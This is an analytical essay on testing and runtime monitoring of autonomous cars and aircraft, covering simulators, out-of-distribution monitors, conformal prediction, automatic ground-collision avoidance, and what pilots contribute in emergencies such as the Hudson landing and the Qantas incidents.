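Programmers traditionally built driving simulators from hand-made scenes or recorded drives. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, further training let the model produce both camera images and readings for lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant. The simulator can also start from a recording of a real event and generate what happens next.

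A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are limited by the road data that companies collect, while the new simulator can explore situations the fleet has never encountered. Her claim is plausible because Genie 3 draws on much broader knowledge than driving records contain. This breadth partly answers the earlier objection that a program trained on data with few rare cases will produce only variations of familiar situations.

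However, a convincing image of an elephant doesn't show whether the simulated elephant will react to an approaching car as a real one would, or how often cars meet elephants. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the simulated worlds for training too. If a company trains and tests a car in the same simulator, the car may do well by learning the simulator's quirks, so an independent simulator or a test track would provide stronger evidence.

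### Missing conditions and wrong frequencies

A search can find only failures that its simulator can represent. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or the state of the road signs, so a crash caused by a sign hidden under snow could never appear in their results, however many tests they ran. Similarly, a search through simulated flight plans could have found the fault that stopped the UK's system in 2023 only if the simulator included waypoints with duplicate codes.

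The probabilities also depend on how often the testers assume each condition occurs. In the icy road example, they assumed that ice and pedestrians stepping out were independent. If pedestrians are ten times as likely to end up in the road when it is icy, because they slip off the kerb, the true failure rate is ten in a million instead of one. The testers wouldn't discover the false assumption by doing more runs, but with better data they could correct the weights without repeating the runs. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability means little unless testers can estimate how ordinary traffic behaves, but add that a search can still find dangerous situations efficiently when this estimate is inaccurate. This is a good reason to trust these methods more for finding faults than for measuring failure rates.

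Developers reply that simulators keep improving. Engineers can turn each near miss or incident that a fleet records into a new scene, vary it in thousands of ways, and replay it for every later version of the software. Researchers are also collecting more data on ordinary traffic. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record road users' movements for use in simulations.

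I find this reply convincing for failures that give some warning. If a car brakes late for a fallen tree and stops just in time, engineers can simulate heavier rain or a higher speed and fix the problem across the fleet before anyone is hurt. The reply is much less convincing for failures with no earlier near miss, because engineers can add that scene to the simulator only after the accident.

A single recording, like the single long stop in the braking example, also gives only a very rough idea of how often such an event happens. Once the simulated car does something the real one didn't, the simulator has to predict how other road users would have reacted. Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling this behaviour make the simulation differ from reality.

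Three months after announcing the simulator, Waymo paused its freeway service because of construction sites, which are far more common than elephants. The pause doesn't show that the simulator couldn't represent those sites, since the engineers may not have searched for the right combination of conditions. A company could investigate by rerunning the search on a year-old version of the simulator, without using any knowledge of what happened since, and counting how many of the past year's incidents the search finds.

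## Recognising an unfamiliar situation during operation

Some failures will first appear in service, however thoroughly engineers test a system. The system may still avoid an accident if it detects in time that it is outside its competence, because it can then slow down, abandon a landing or call for human help. The detection method has to catch the dangerous cases without constantly raising false alarms.

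### Operating limits, training data and model errors

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One uses a list of rules to check the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Instruments other than the camera supply these figures. Engineers can verify such rules fairly easily, but the rules cover only what somebody wrote down and an instrument can measure. The stated domain also required clear daylight, which the monitor couldn't check because the dataset had no weather information.

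An image can satisfy every rule and still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. A separate monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values). It raises an alarm if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

The network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The last monitor therefore checks the network's internal values. It stores the ranges these values took when the network found runways correctly in training, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin and Bruvik, 2026) proposes a similar check for another runway network, partly because EASA's guidance requires evidence about how such a network represents its situation.

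### Distance from the training data and disagreement between models

Checking one property at a time misses unusual combinations. In an engine whose temperature and pressure normally rise together, a high temperature with a low pressure is a warning sign, even if each reading is within its usual range. A distance measure can detect such combinations. The monitor describes each situation as a list of numbers and raises an alarm if the list is further than a set threshold from the nearest training examples. The result depends on which numbers the engineers choose. The flight plan that stopped the UK's system in 2023 would probably have been close to thousands of ordinary plans, unless the list recorded duplicate waypoint codes.

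Engineers can also train several models from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. The training data make the outputs similar on familiar inputs, but they may diverge on unfamiliar ones. However, the models can also all make the same error. For example, all five copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast a far too weak Hurricane Lee, so a monitor that relied on disagreement could easily have missed the problem.

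### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway, and its engineers want a range that is right 90 percent of the time. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

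1. Set aside n landings that played no part in training, say 999.
2. Run the network on one image from each landing and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. Here α is 0.1, so this is the 900th smallest error. Call it q, and suppose it is 12 metres.
4. For each new landing, report the network's estimate plus or minus q.

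The guarantee is

P(the true distance is within q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because, if the new landing is of the same kind as the 999 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 smallest. The guarantee still holds if the network predicts poorly, though q will then be large.

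The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 landings is equally probable. A novel condition breaks this assumption. If none of the 999 earlier landings took place in fog, the error in fog might be 200 metres, and the system would still report plus or minus 12 metres. Variants for shifted data generally require engineers to know how much more common each kind of input has become, so that they can reweight the calibration data. They cannot do this for a kind of input that never appeared in that data.

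The guarantee is also an average over all landings. If 5 percent of them happen at night, the range could be right for 94.7 percent of day landings and no night landings, and still be right for 90 percent overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for every condition separately without further assumptions about the data. Engineers can calibrate day and night landings separately, but a rare condition may not have enough examples for this. There may also be too few examples when α is very small. For a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the method needs about a billion calibration landings, and with fewer it can only return an infinitely wide range.

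Engineers can use the same ranking argument to set an alarm. If the monitor goes off only when a flight is further from the training data than all 999 calibration flights, the chance of a false alarm on a familiar flight is at most one in 1,000. The argument gives no such bound on the chance of missing an unfamiliar flight, which depends on whether the distance measure captures what is unusual about that flight.

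### When most alarms are false

Most alarms for novel flights are false for the same reason as most alarms for rare dangers on the road. Suppose one flight in 100,000 is truly novel. A detector catches 99 percent of these flights and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others. Out of 10 million flights:

| | Flights | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 99 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

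Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms, roughly 1 percent, are genuine. Catching every novel flight would hardly change this, because almost all the alarms come from ordinary flights. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one flight in 100,000.

A pilot who makes 12,000 flights in a career would get about 12 false alarms and have an 11 percent chance of ever getting a genuine one. A remote operator responsible for 1,000 flights a day would get one false alarm a day and a genuine one about every 100 days. Neither could learn from experience what a genuine alarm looks like, and both might reasonably expect the next alarm to be false. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which pilots tuned out ground-collision warnings or switched the system off because of false alarms.

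The alarm is still very informative because it raises the probability of a novel situation from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. Whether that is useful depends on what the response involves. If the remote operator spends five minutes checking each alarm, finding one novel flight takes about eight and a half hours of work, which an airline might gladly pay for. If the response is to divert the aircraft, the airline will divert about 100 ordinary flights for each novel one.

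Engineers also have to express the false-alarm rate per flight, even though many monitors check every image. A camera taking ten images a second during a three-minute approach produces 1,800 images. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, 83 percent of approaches would have at least one. In practice, fewer approaches would be affected, because neighbouring images are similar and false alarms tend to cluster. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for several suspicious images in a row, but this delays the warning. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), which concerns programs that predict the paths of other road users, treats this as a trade-off between the delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms.

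### Recent tests in landing and driving

The detector in the example is far better than those in recent tests. Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The network made a mistake on 20.2 percent of the images, including those where it placed the runway's outline badly. The percentages below are calculated from their published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Mistakes caught | Rejected images that were mistakes |
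|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20 percent in the last column. On these images, only the monitor that monitored the network itself was clearly better than chance at finding mistakes; the first two were hardly better. This is a harsh test of the operating limits, since an aircraft shouldn't rely on the network outside them even when it is right. Together, the monitors caught about half the mistakes but also rejected correct results on 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems.

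The monitors ranked differently on artificially degraded images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the internal monitor caught only 6 percent of the mistakes. In moderate fog, the image-property monitor rejected 79 percent of images, although the network was right about 74 percent of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the image-property monitor caught only 16 percent of the mistakes, presumably because the blur changed the four measured properties too little to trigger a rejection.

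In driving, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor for objects that a lidar detector misses. The monitor uses the detector's internal values from four successive frames, half a second apart. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained at least one missed road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car.

| Bad frames caught | Good frames flagged |
|---|---|
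| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

To catch 95 percent of the bad frames, the monitor has to flag 79 percent of all frames, and only 18 percent of the flagged frames are bad. The main difficulty is that the monitor can't separate good frames from bad ones very well, not that bad frames are rare, since 15 percent of all frames were bad. With a single frame instead of four, it flagged 82 percent of good frames at the same setting, so the extra frames helped a little. The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying bad frames, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence.

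Many studies rate a detector by the chance that it gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. This chance was 70 percent for the lidar monitor, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for software that learns by trial and error, warns against choosing a detector on this measure alone. For one type of anomaly, the detector that did better on it also raised more false alarms when set to catch 95 percent of bad cases.

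### Runtime assurance

Unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of danger. A car can safely pass an unfamiliar animal, such as an elephant, and it can hit an ordinary lorry. Runtime assurance instead measures how close the system is to harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, runs the system. A simple monitor checks the system's state and the primary controller's commands, and switches to a backup controller just before a safe recovery would become impossible.

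Waiting until the system reaches the limit would be too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is certain to. If a car at speed v can brake at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if

v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor runs every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes at about 27 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors.

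An aircraft often has no such short formula, so the monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state. It checks that the manoeuvre would stay within the limits and end in a state the vehicle can safely remain in. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle at a safe height while its fuel lasts. The simulation has to cover a short period because its errors grow with time.

Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup to the highest standard, and these can be much simpler than the primary controller. The system then doesn't rely on a hard-to-approve neural network as its final safeguard, and engineers can update the network without invalidating the evidence for the monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

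### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The system finds the aircraft's position by satellite navigation and looks up the ground ahead in a stored map. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). When that path is about to meet the terrain, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre, though the pilot can override it.

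Skoog's 2009 NASA presentation, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, ranks the system's design priorities: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and then prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. By 2009, over 40 pilots had evaluated the system on a research F-16, in more than 2,500 automatic recoveries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft made about 1,600 more in 141 flight hours of later tests.

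In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. That total involves some judgement, because some pilots might have recovered without help, though an unconscious pilot could hardly have done so. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 crashes. This is an estimate of capability that a count of saves can't confirm. The system is also on the F-35, and Aviation Week's *U.S.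 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to add it to two more types.

A version for light aircraft shows how hard it is to avoid false alarms. Hook and colleagues tested NASA's software with a model of the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. In simulation, it prevented a collision in 98.45 percent of 49,804 activations and failed in about 770. They then fed it recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, none of which had hit the ground. The system would have taken control unnecessarily at least once on over 30 percent of those flights.

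Most of the unneeded activations were near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. The researchers had tried to suppress activations around runways, but practice landings and emergency training still set the system off. The recordings lacked wind data and sometimes gave the wrong height, which may explain some of the false alarms. But in the simulations, too, most activations came earlier than necessary. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce interruptions.

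### The need for a measurable limit and a safe state

Auto GCAS pulls up an aircraft that is heading for the ground, whatever the cause. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or distracted, or a computer may have failed in a way nobody imagined. The same pull-up works in all these cases as long as the controls still work, so the designers only had to predict the danger, not its causes. Runtime assurance is therefore one of the few defences against a black swan, provided the event leads to a danger the monitor can measure.

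The method works unusually well for height above the ground because mountains do not move and can be mapped in advance. But the map may lack a new radio mast, and false satellite signals could give the wrong position for the aircraft. A monitor that can override the pilot can also cause an accident if its measurements are wrong, as the 737 MAX software did, which is why Skoog's list starts with doing no harm.

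A map cannot show where pedestrians will be, so a car's monitor has to detect them as they appear. If the monitor relies on the same camera and network as the primary controller, it may miss the same pedestrians. A separate radar can trigger the brakes without identifying the obstacle, but it has to distinguish a stopped lorry from a harmless metal sign.

A runway detector is used to estimate the aircraft's position, so its output has to be checked without knowing the true position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses more signals than it needs and checks that they agree. The network locates several points on the runway, and the program rejects the result if their positions are inconsistent. This can detect one misplaced point,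 but not a set of errors that are consistent with each other, such as when the network accurately locates the points on the wrong runway.

The backup also needs somewhere safe to go. A slow Cessna close to rising ground may not have the power to climb over it, and in the simulations the system protected the aircraft less well at low speed. A backup that stops a car may leave it on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An airliner over an ocean can't stop, so its backup may have to fly for hours and then land, possibly with the damage or false readings that caused the trouble.

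## What pilots and operators contribute when something unexpected happens

When an airliner's automation can't handle a situation, the crew is usually the fallback. It is hard to say how good a fallback they are, because investigators study the accidents people cause, but hardly anyone counts how often people prevent one.

### Why rescues go unrecorded

Suppose an autopilot levels off too low on a flight towards mountains. If the pilots don't notice and the aircraft hits a ridge, investigators may spend a year on the accident and will probably list the crew's inattention among its causes. If a pilot notices, switches off the autopilot and climbs, the flight lands on time and probably nobody records the incident.

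*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), cites analyses that implicate human error in up to 80 percent of accidents. This figure covers only accidents that happened, so it leaves out any that pilots prevented. Planners have nevertheless used it to argue for aircraft with fewer people in control, or none. The researchers compare this omission with a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. Wald argued for putting armour where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. The Allies had at first assumed that the armour should go where the holes were thickest.

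Researchers interviewed 12 air traffic controllers. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what people did well. The controllers saw coping with disturbances as "what they get paid to do". The forms don't encourage such reports either. NASA's national database of incident reports has 14 categories for the type of anomaly and only four for what a controller did about it.

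### How often crews deal with malfunctions

The usual estimate comes from the 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*. The working group brought together American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers. It used data from trained observers who had watched crews on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers.

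The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 percent of flights. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 percent, and only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned.

Twenty percent of 38.7 million airline flights a year is nearly 8 million flights with a malfunction, but the crew didn't save the flight in every case. The group counts anything that can complicate a flight and might reduce its safety margins as a threat. Crews regularly handle malfunctions by following a checklist, which a computer might do just as well. Holbrook and colleagues repeat the 20 percent figure but describe these as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which is stronger than the original wording.

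The malfunctions that matter most here are those with no checklist and those that involve several failures and checklists at once. The group found cases of both and called them rare, but gave no rate. Some interviewees feared that failures without a checklist were becoming more common, because aircraft systems now depend on one another so much that manufacturers can't test every combination.

Malfunctions were a threat in over half of the 20 major incidents, which the group counts as successes for the crew, and a factor in only 15 percent of the 26 accidents. These figures don't give a reliable recovery rate, because the group picked events that involved control of the flight path and warned that their frequencies don't represent flying in general. Crews also made errors in flying the aircraft by hand, according to over 60 percent of the accident reports.

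Even with a complete record of flights, analysts could disagree about what counts as a success. An approach is unstabilized when, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, and airlines normally tell pilots to abandon it and try again. In the observers' data, crews continued to a landing in 97 percent of unstabilized approaches. Something was out of limits, such as the touchdown point, in 10 percent of the approaches, and the other 87 percent ended in normal landings. Those normal landings are successes if judged by outcome but errors, like the other 10 percent, if judged by compliance with the rules.

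Holbrook and colleagues tried to find recoveries directly. They asked 21 airline pilots, between flights, to describe an unexpected event they had experienced. They also trained a neural network on recordings from 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, to recognise the earlier warning signs. Then they looked for flights that showed the signs but weren't too fast at 1,000 feet. On one of these flights, the selected speed was unusually high. When it was reset, the network's estimate of the danger dropped sharply.

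An airline could use this method to find recoveries that nobody reported. It can't show that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, since most fast approaches end safely, and a computer could have made the same correction. The study gives examples but doesn't estimate how often such rescues happen. *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions* (Holbrook, 2021) still described the data on such behaviour as largely unexploited. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the FAA, says researchers still need data on how crews cope in daily operations.

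### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

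The airline's checklist for losing both engines was designed for failures above 20,000 feet, but the aircraft was at about 3,000. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, tried to restart the engines but ran out of time long before he could finish the checklist. Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail, well before the checklist called for it, which kept the flight computers powered. He considered two airports, decided that he could reach neither, and chose to land on the river.

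Automation helped too. The aircraft was slow in the last seconds, and the flight computers limited the angle at which the wings met the air, so the captain could pull the nose up without stalling. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group quotes the NTSB's view that this protection "played a positive role". *AeroSafety World* puts the descent rate at touchdown at 12.5 feet per second, fast enough to damage the aircraft but not to break it up.

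Investigators later asked pilots to fly the return to an airport in a simulator. When they turned back immediately, they reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. In a run that added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the aircraft crashed.

A computer wouldn't need 35 seconds to respond. The avionics company Garmin now sells a function for light aircraft that, when the engine fails, finds an airport within gliding distance and steers towards it. Something similar on the A320 might have reached LaGuardia, and might have flown more precisely than the pilots in the simulator. But if its chances of reaching the runway were also about even, it would have been about as likely to crash in a crowded city. To choose the river, the program would have needed to treat water as a possible place to land and compare the risks. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance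 of survival.

*Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports, from the NTSB's findings, that the outcome also depended on luck. The aircraft happened to carry slides that doubled as rafts, although this flight didn't require them, and rescuers took about 64 people from them (AeroSafety World, 2010). It was daylight, and ferries were close by. On a stormy night, the same decision could have killed many of the passengers, even though it would have been just as good a decision.

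### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes significant damage to the aircraft's structure and systems. According to Lacagnina's *Uncontained Failure* (2013), pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring.

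The flight computers kept the aircraft controllable, and the monitoring system displayed a long series of failure messages, many with a checklist attached. The crew spent about 50 minutes on these. They followed most of the instructions but declined to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they didn't know whether the damaged fuel system would hold. They also tested the controls before committing to a landing.

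The program for calculating landing distance gave no answer at first. The runway was dry, so the crew removed the wet-runway settings, and the program then predicted a landing with 100 metres to spare. After the plane stopped, fuel was leaking near hot brakes and the crew couldn't shut down one engine. An emergency evacuation would have sent passengers down slides towards both hazards, so the crew kept them on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam, and nobody was hurt.

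Once the aircraft was in stable flight, a simple autopilot could have helped a good deal by holding it near the airport. Engineers on the ground would then have had time to study the problem, provided the radio link had survived. The later steps look harder to automate. A program that carried out every checklist as written would have tried to pump fuel through a damaged wing. This might have done no harm, but the crew had good reason not to risk it.

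The flight had five pilots in the cockpit because two senior captains were there to carry out checks, as the Centre for Aviation's *ATSB* notes. Short flights usually have two pilots, so this one is weaker evidence of what an ordinary crew can do than it looks, and regulators deciding whether one pilot is enough can't learn much from it.

### Qantas 72

Two years earlier, another Qantas crew had to recover an aircraft that its own computers had put in danger. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of the three units that supply flight data began to send false readings. Some were brief spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The computers were designed to filter out such spikes, but according to the ATSB's final report, the filter could fail if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first.

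The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down, throwing people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later they did it again. The two dives injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on his control stick. He reported that the aircraft seemed not to respond at first, and then did. No checklist told the crew which unit to switch off. They were getting warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast, which couldn't both be true. They treated the warnings as false, flew by hand and diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, because they couldn't rule out a third dive.

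A simpler automatic response would have been better in this case. The computers received three measurements of the angle of attack, and only one unit was faulty. If the computers had always used the middle value, they would have ignored the spikes. Airbus redesigned the filter afterwards. The ATSB knew of only one such dive in 28 million flight hours on this aircraft type and the related A340, which helps explain why nobody had found the fault before.

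It is less clear that the crew saved this aircraft than it is for the other two flights, because the false commands were short and a third might never have come. The crew did land without further injuries, even though they no longer trusted the aircraft and its instruments contradicted one another.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch in the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

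Petrov considered why a country would start a nuclear war and how it would probably do it, and the software had no information about either. But a fairly simple rule requiring radar to confirm a launch before the system reported an attack would have produced the same answer. In a real attack, that rule would have shortened the warning by several minutes.

Petrov's one correct judgement is also weak evidence of how well people judge alarms. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right that night, and there are no real attacks on record to test such an officer against. It is also uncertain whether a different report from Petrov would have led to a launch, because the decision was not his. Earlier that month, Soviet officers and a fighter pilot mistook a Korean airliner for a military intruder and shot it down, killing 269 people.

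### Recoveries less errors

Deciding whether crews make flying safer requires counting the failures they recover from and the accidents they cause. Let a be the probability, on each flight, that the automation meets something that would destroy the aircraft if there were no crew. Let r be the share of these cases in which a crew recovers, and e the probability that a crew causes a fatal accident on a flight that the automation would have completed safely. The rates of fatal accidents per flight are then

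without a crew: a

with a crew: a(1 − r) + e

The crew makes the flight safer if ar is greater than e.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that something happens that the automation can't handle once in 100,000 flights, that crews recover 99 percent of the time, and that crews cause one fatal accident in 10 million flights. In 10 million flights, the automation fails 100 times. Crews save 99 of those flights and lose one, and they cause a fatal accident on another flight that was in no danger. That makes two fatal accidents with crews and 100 without them.

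The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes. All the figures are invented, and all except the percentages are per 10 million flights.

| Case | Automation defeated | Crews recover | Accidents crews cause | Fatal accidents with crews | Without crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 99% | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Crews recover half as often | 100 | 49.5% | 1 | 51.5 | 100 |
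| Crews cause 100 times as many accidents | 100 | 99% | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Automation defeated 200 times less often | 0.5 | 99% | 1 | about 1 | 0.5 |

A moderate change in the crews' skill doesn't reverse the result. To reverse it, crews would have to recover only 1 percent of the time or cause about a hundred times as many accidents. The result also reverses if automation improves about a hundredfold, so that fewer than one flight in 10 million presents a situation it can't handle. This last change is the most plausible, because designers can keep improving automation, while it's hard to imagine trained pilots becoming a hundred times worse.

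The example also shows why the 80 percent figure for human error is a poor guide. If crews recovered 99.75 percent of the time instead of 99, there would be 1.25 fatal accidents in 10 million flights, and crew error would have caused 1 of those 1.25, or 80 percent. Removing the crews would prevent that accident but add 99.75 others.

Real accident rates can't show whether crews make flights safer, because very different inputs lead to the same rate. The starting assumptions give two fatal accidents in 10 million flights, close to the airlines' actual record of one in 5.6 million. Now suppose that the automation meets something it can't handle only 1.25 times in 10 million flights, that crews recover 80 percent of the time, and that they cause 1.75 accidents themselves. The total is again two, but in this case flights would be safer without crews, with 1.25 accidents.

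The two cases differ in the number of rescues. In the first, crews save 99 flights in 10 million, or about 380 a year at the airlines' present volume. In the second, they save one in 10 million, or about four a year. Rescues as dramatic as the one on the Hudson clearly don't happen every day, so if the first case is even roughly right, most rescues must be quiet ones, in which a pilot switches off something that is malfunctioning and carries on. That is possible, because with malfunctions on 20 percent of flights, only one malfunction in 20,000 would have to be beyond the automation. A count of quiet rescues would therefore be more useful to this argument than another famous one, though somebody would have to judge, for each, what the automation would have done if the pilot had not intervened.

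On city streets the balance may already favour automation. Human drivers often crash because of inattention, speeding or drink, and an automated car can usually stop when its software can't handle a situation, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operate, which suggests that human drivers there cause more of these crashes than they prevent. Waymo's record is still too short to show this for deaths.

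### Selected rescues and better automation

Sceptics object that pilots' defenders cite successes such as the Hudson landing, which was made into a film, and overlook crews that turned a minor problem into a crash. In 2015, for example, one engine failed on TransAsia Airways Flight 235 shortly after take-off from Taipei. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but the captain shut that one down by mistake, and 43 people died.

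Some crews who saved their aircraft had also helped cause the emergency. Sarter and colleagues examine 14 accidents in which they judge that the crew prevented the worst outcome, including both Qantas flights and Air Transat Flight 236, which ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001. The Air Transat pilots showed remarkable skill in gliding to a safe landing in the Azores. But investigators found that they had earlier opened a valve that fed fuel from the good side of the aircraft into a leak on the other, so it would be odd to count the whole flight in the crew's favour.

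The objection is right about frequencies, because nobody can estimate the recovery rate r from a list of successes. A fairer method is to collect every case of a particular failure, whatever the result. Sarter and colleagues take a step in this direction by comparing five accidents in which both engines stopped. They attribute the different outcomes partly to the crews' actions, but also point to the conditions at the time. Five accidents are too few to estimate a recovery rate.

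Even a selected case can show that a kind of failure exists. In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the flight controls. The autopilot of the time would have been useless without working controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought the loss of all three systems so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The pilots, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

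A more serious objection is that the automation of 1989 or 2009 doesn't show what future automation will be able to do. After the United accident, NASA engineers wrote software to do what the crew had improvised, steering an aircraft with engine thrust alone. In 1995 it landed an MD-11, the successor to United's DC-10. But the engineers wrote the software after the accident, when they knew what was needed, and it didn't become standard equipment. When a missile destroyed the hydraulics of a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad in 2003, the crew had to steer with the engines by hand, and landed safely.

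Sarter and colleagues expect that hidden faults, unanticipated failures and floods of simultaneous alarms will continue to require pilots, even with advanced technology. This is a reasonable reading of past accidents, but it is also a judgement about how far automation will improve, which we can't determine from those accidents. Some of the cases suggest that better automation could handle such events. The false readings on Qantas 72 needed a better filter, and a program can start gliding towards a runway without the delay that surprise causes in a pilot.

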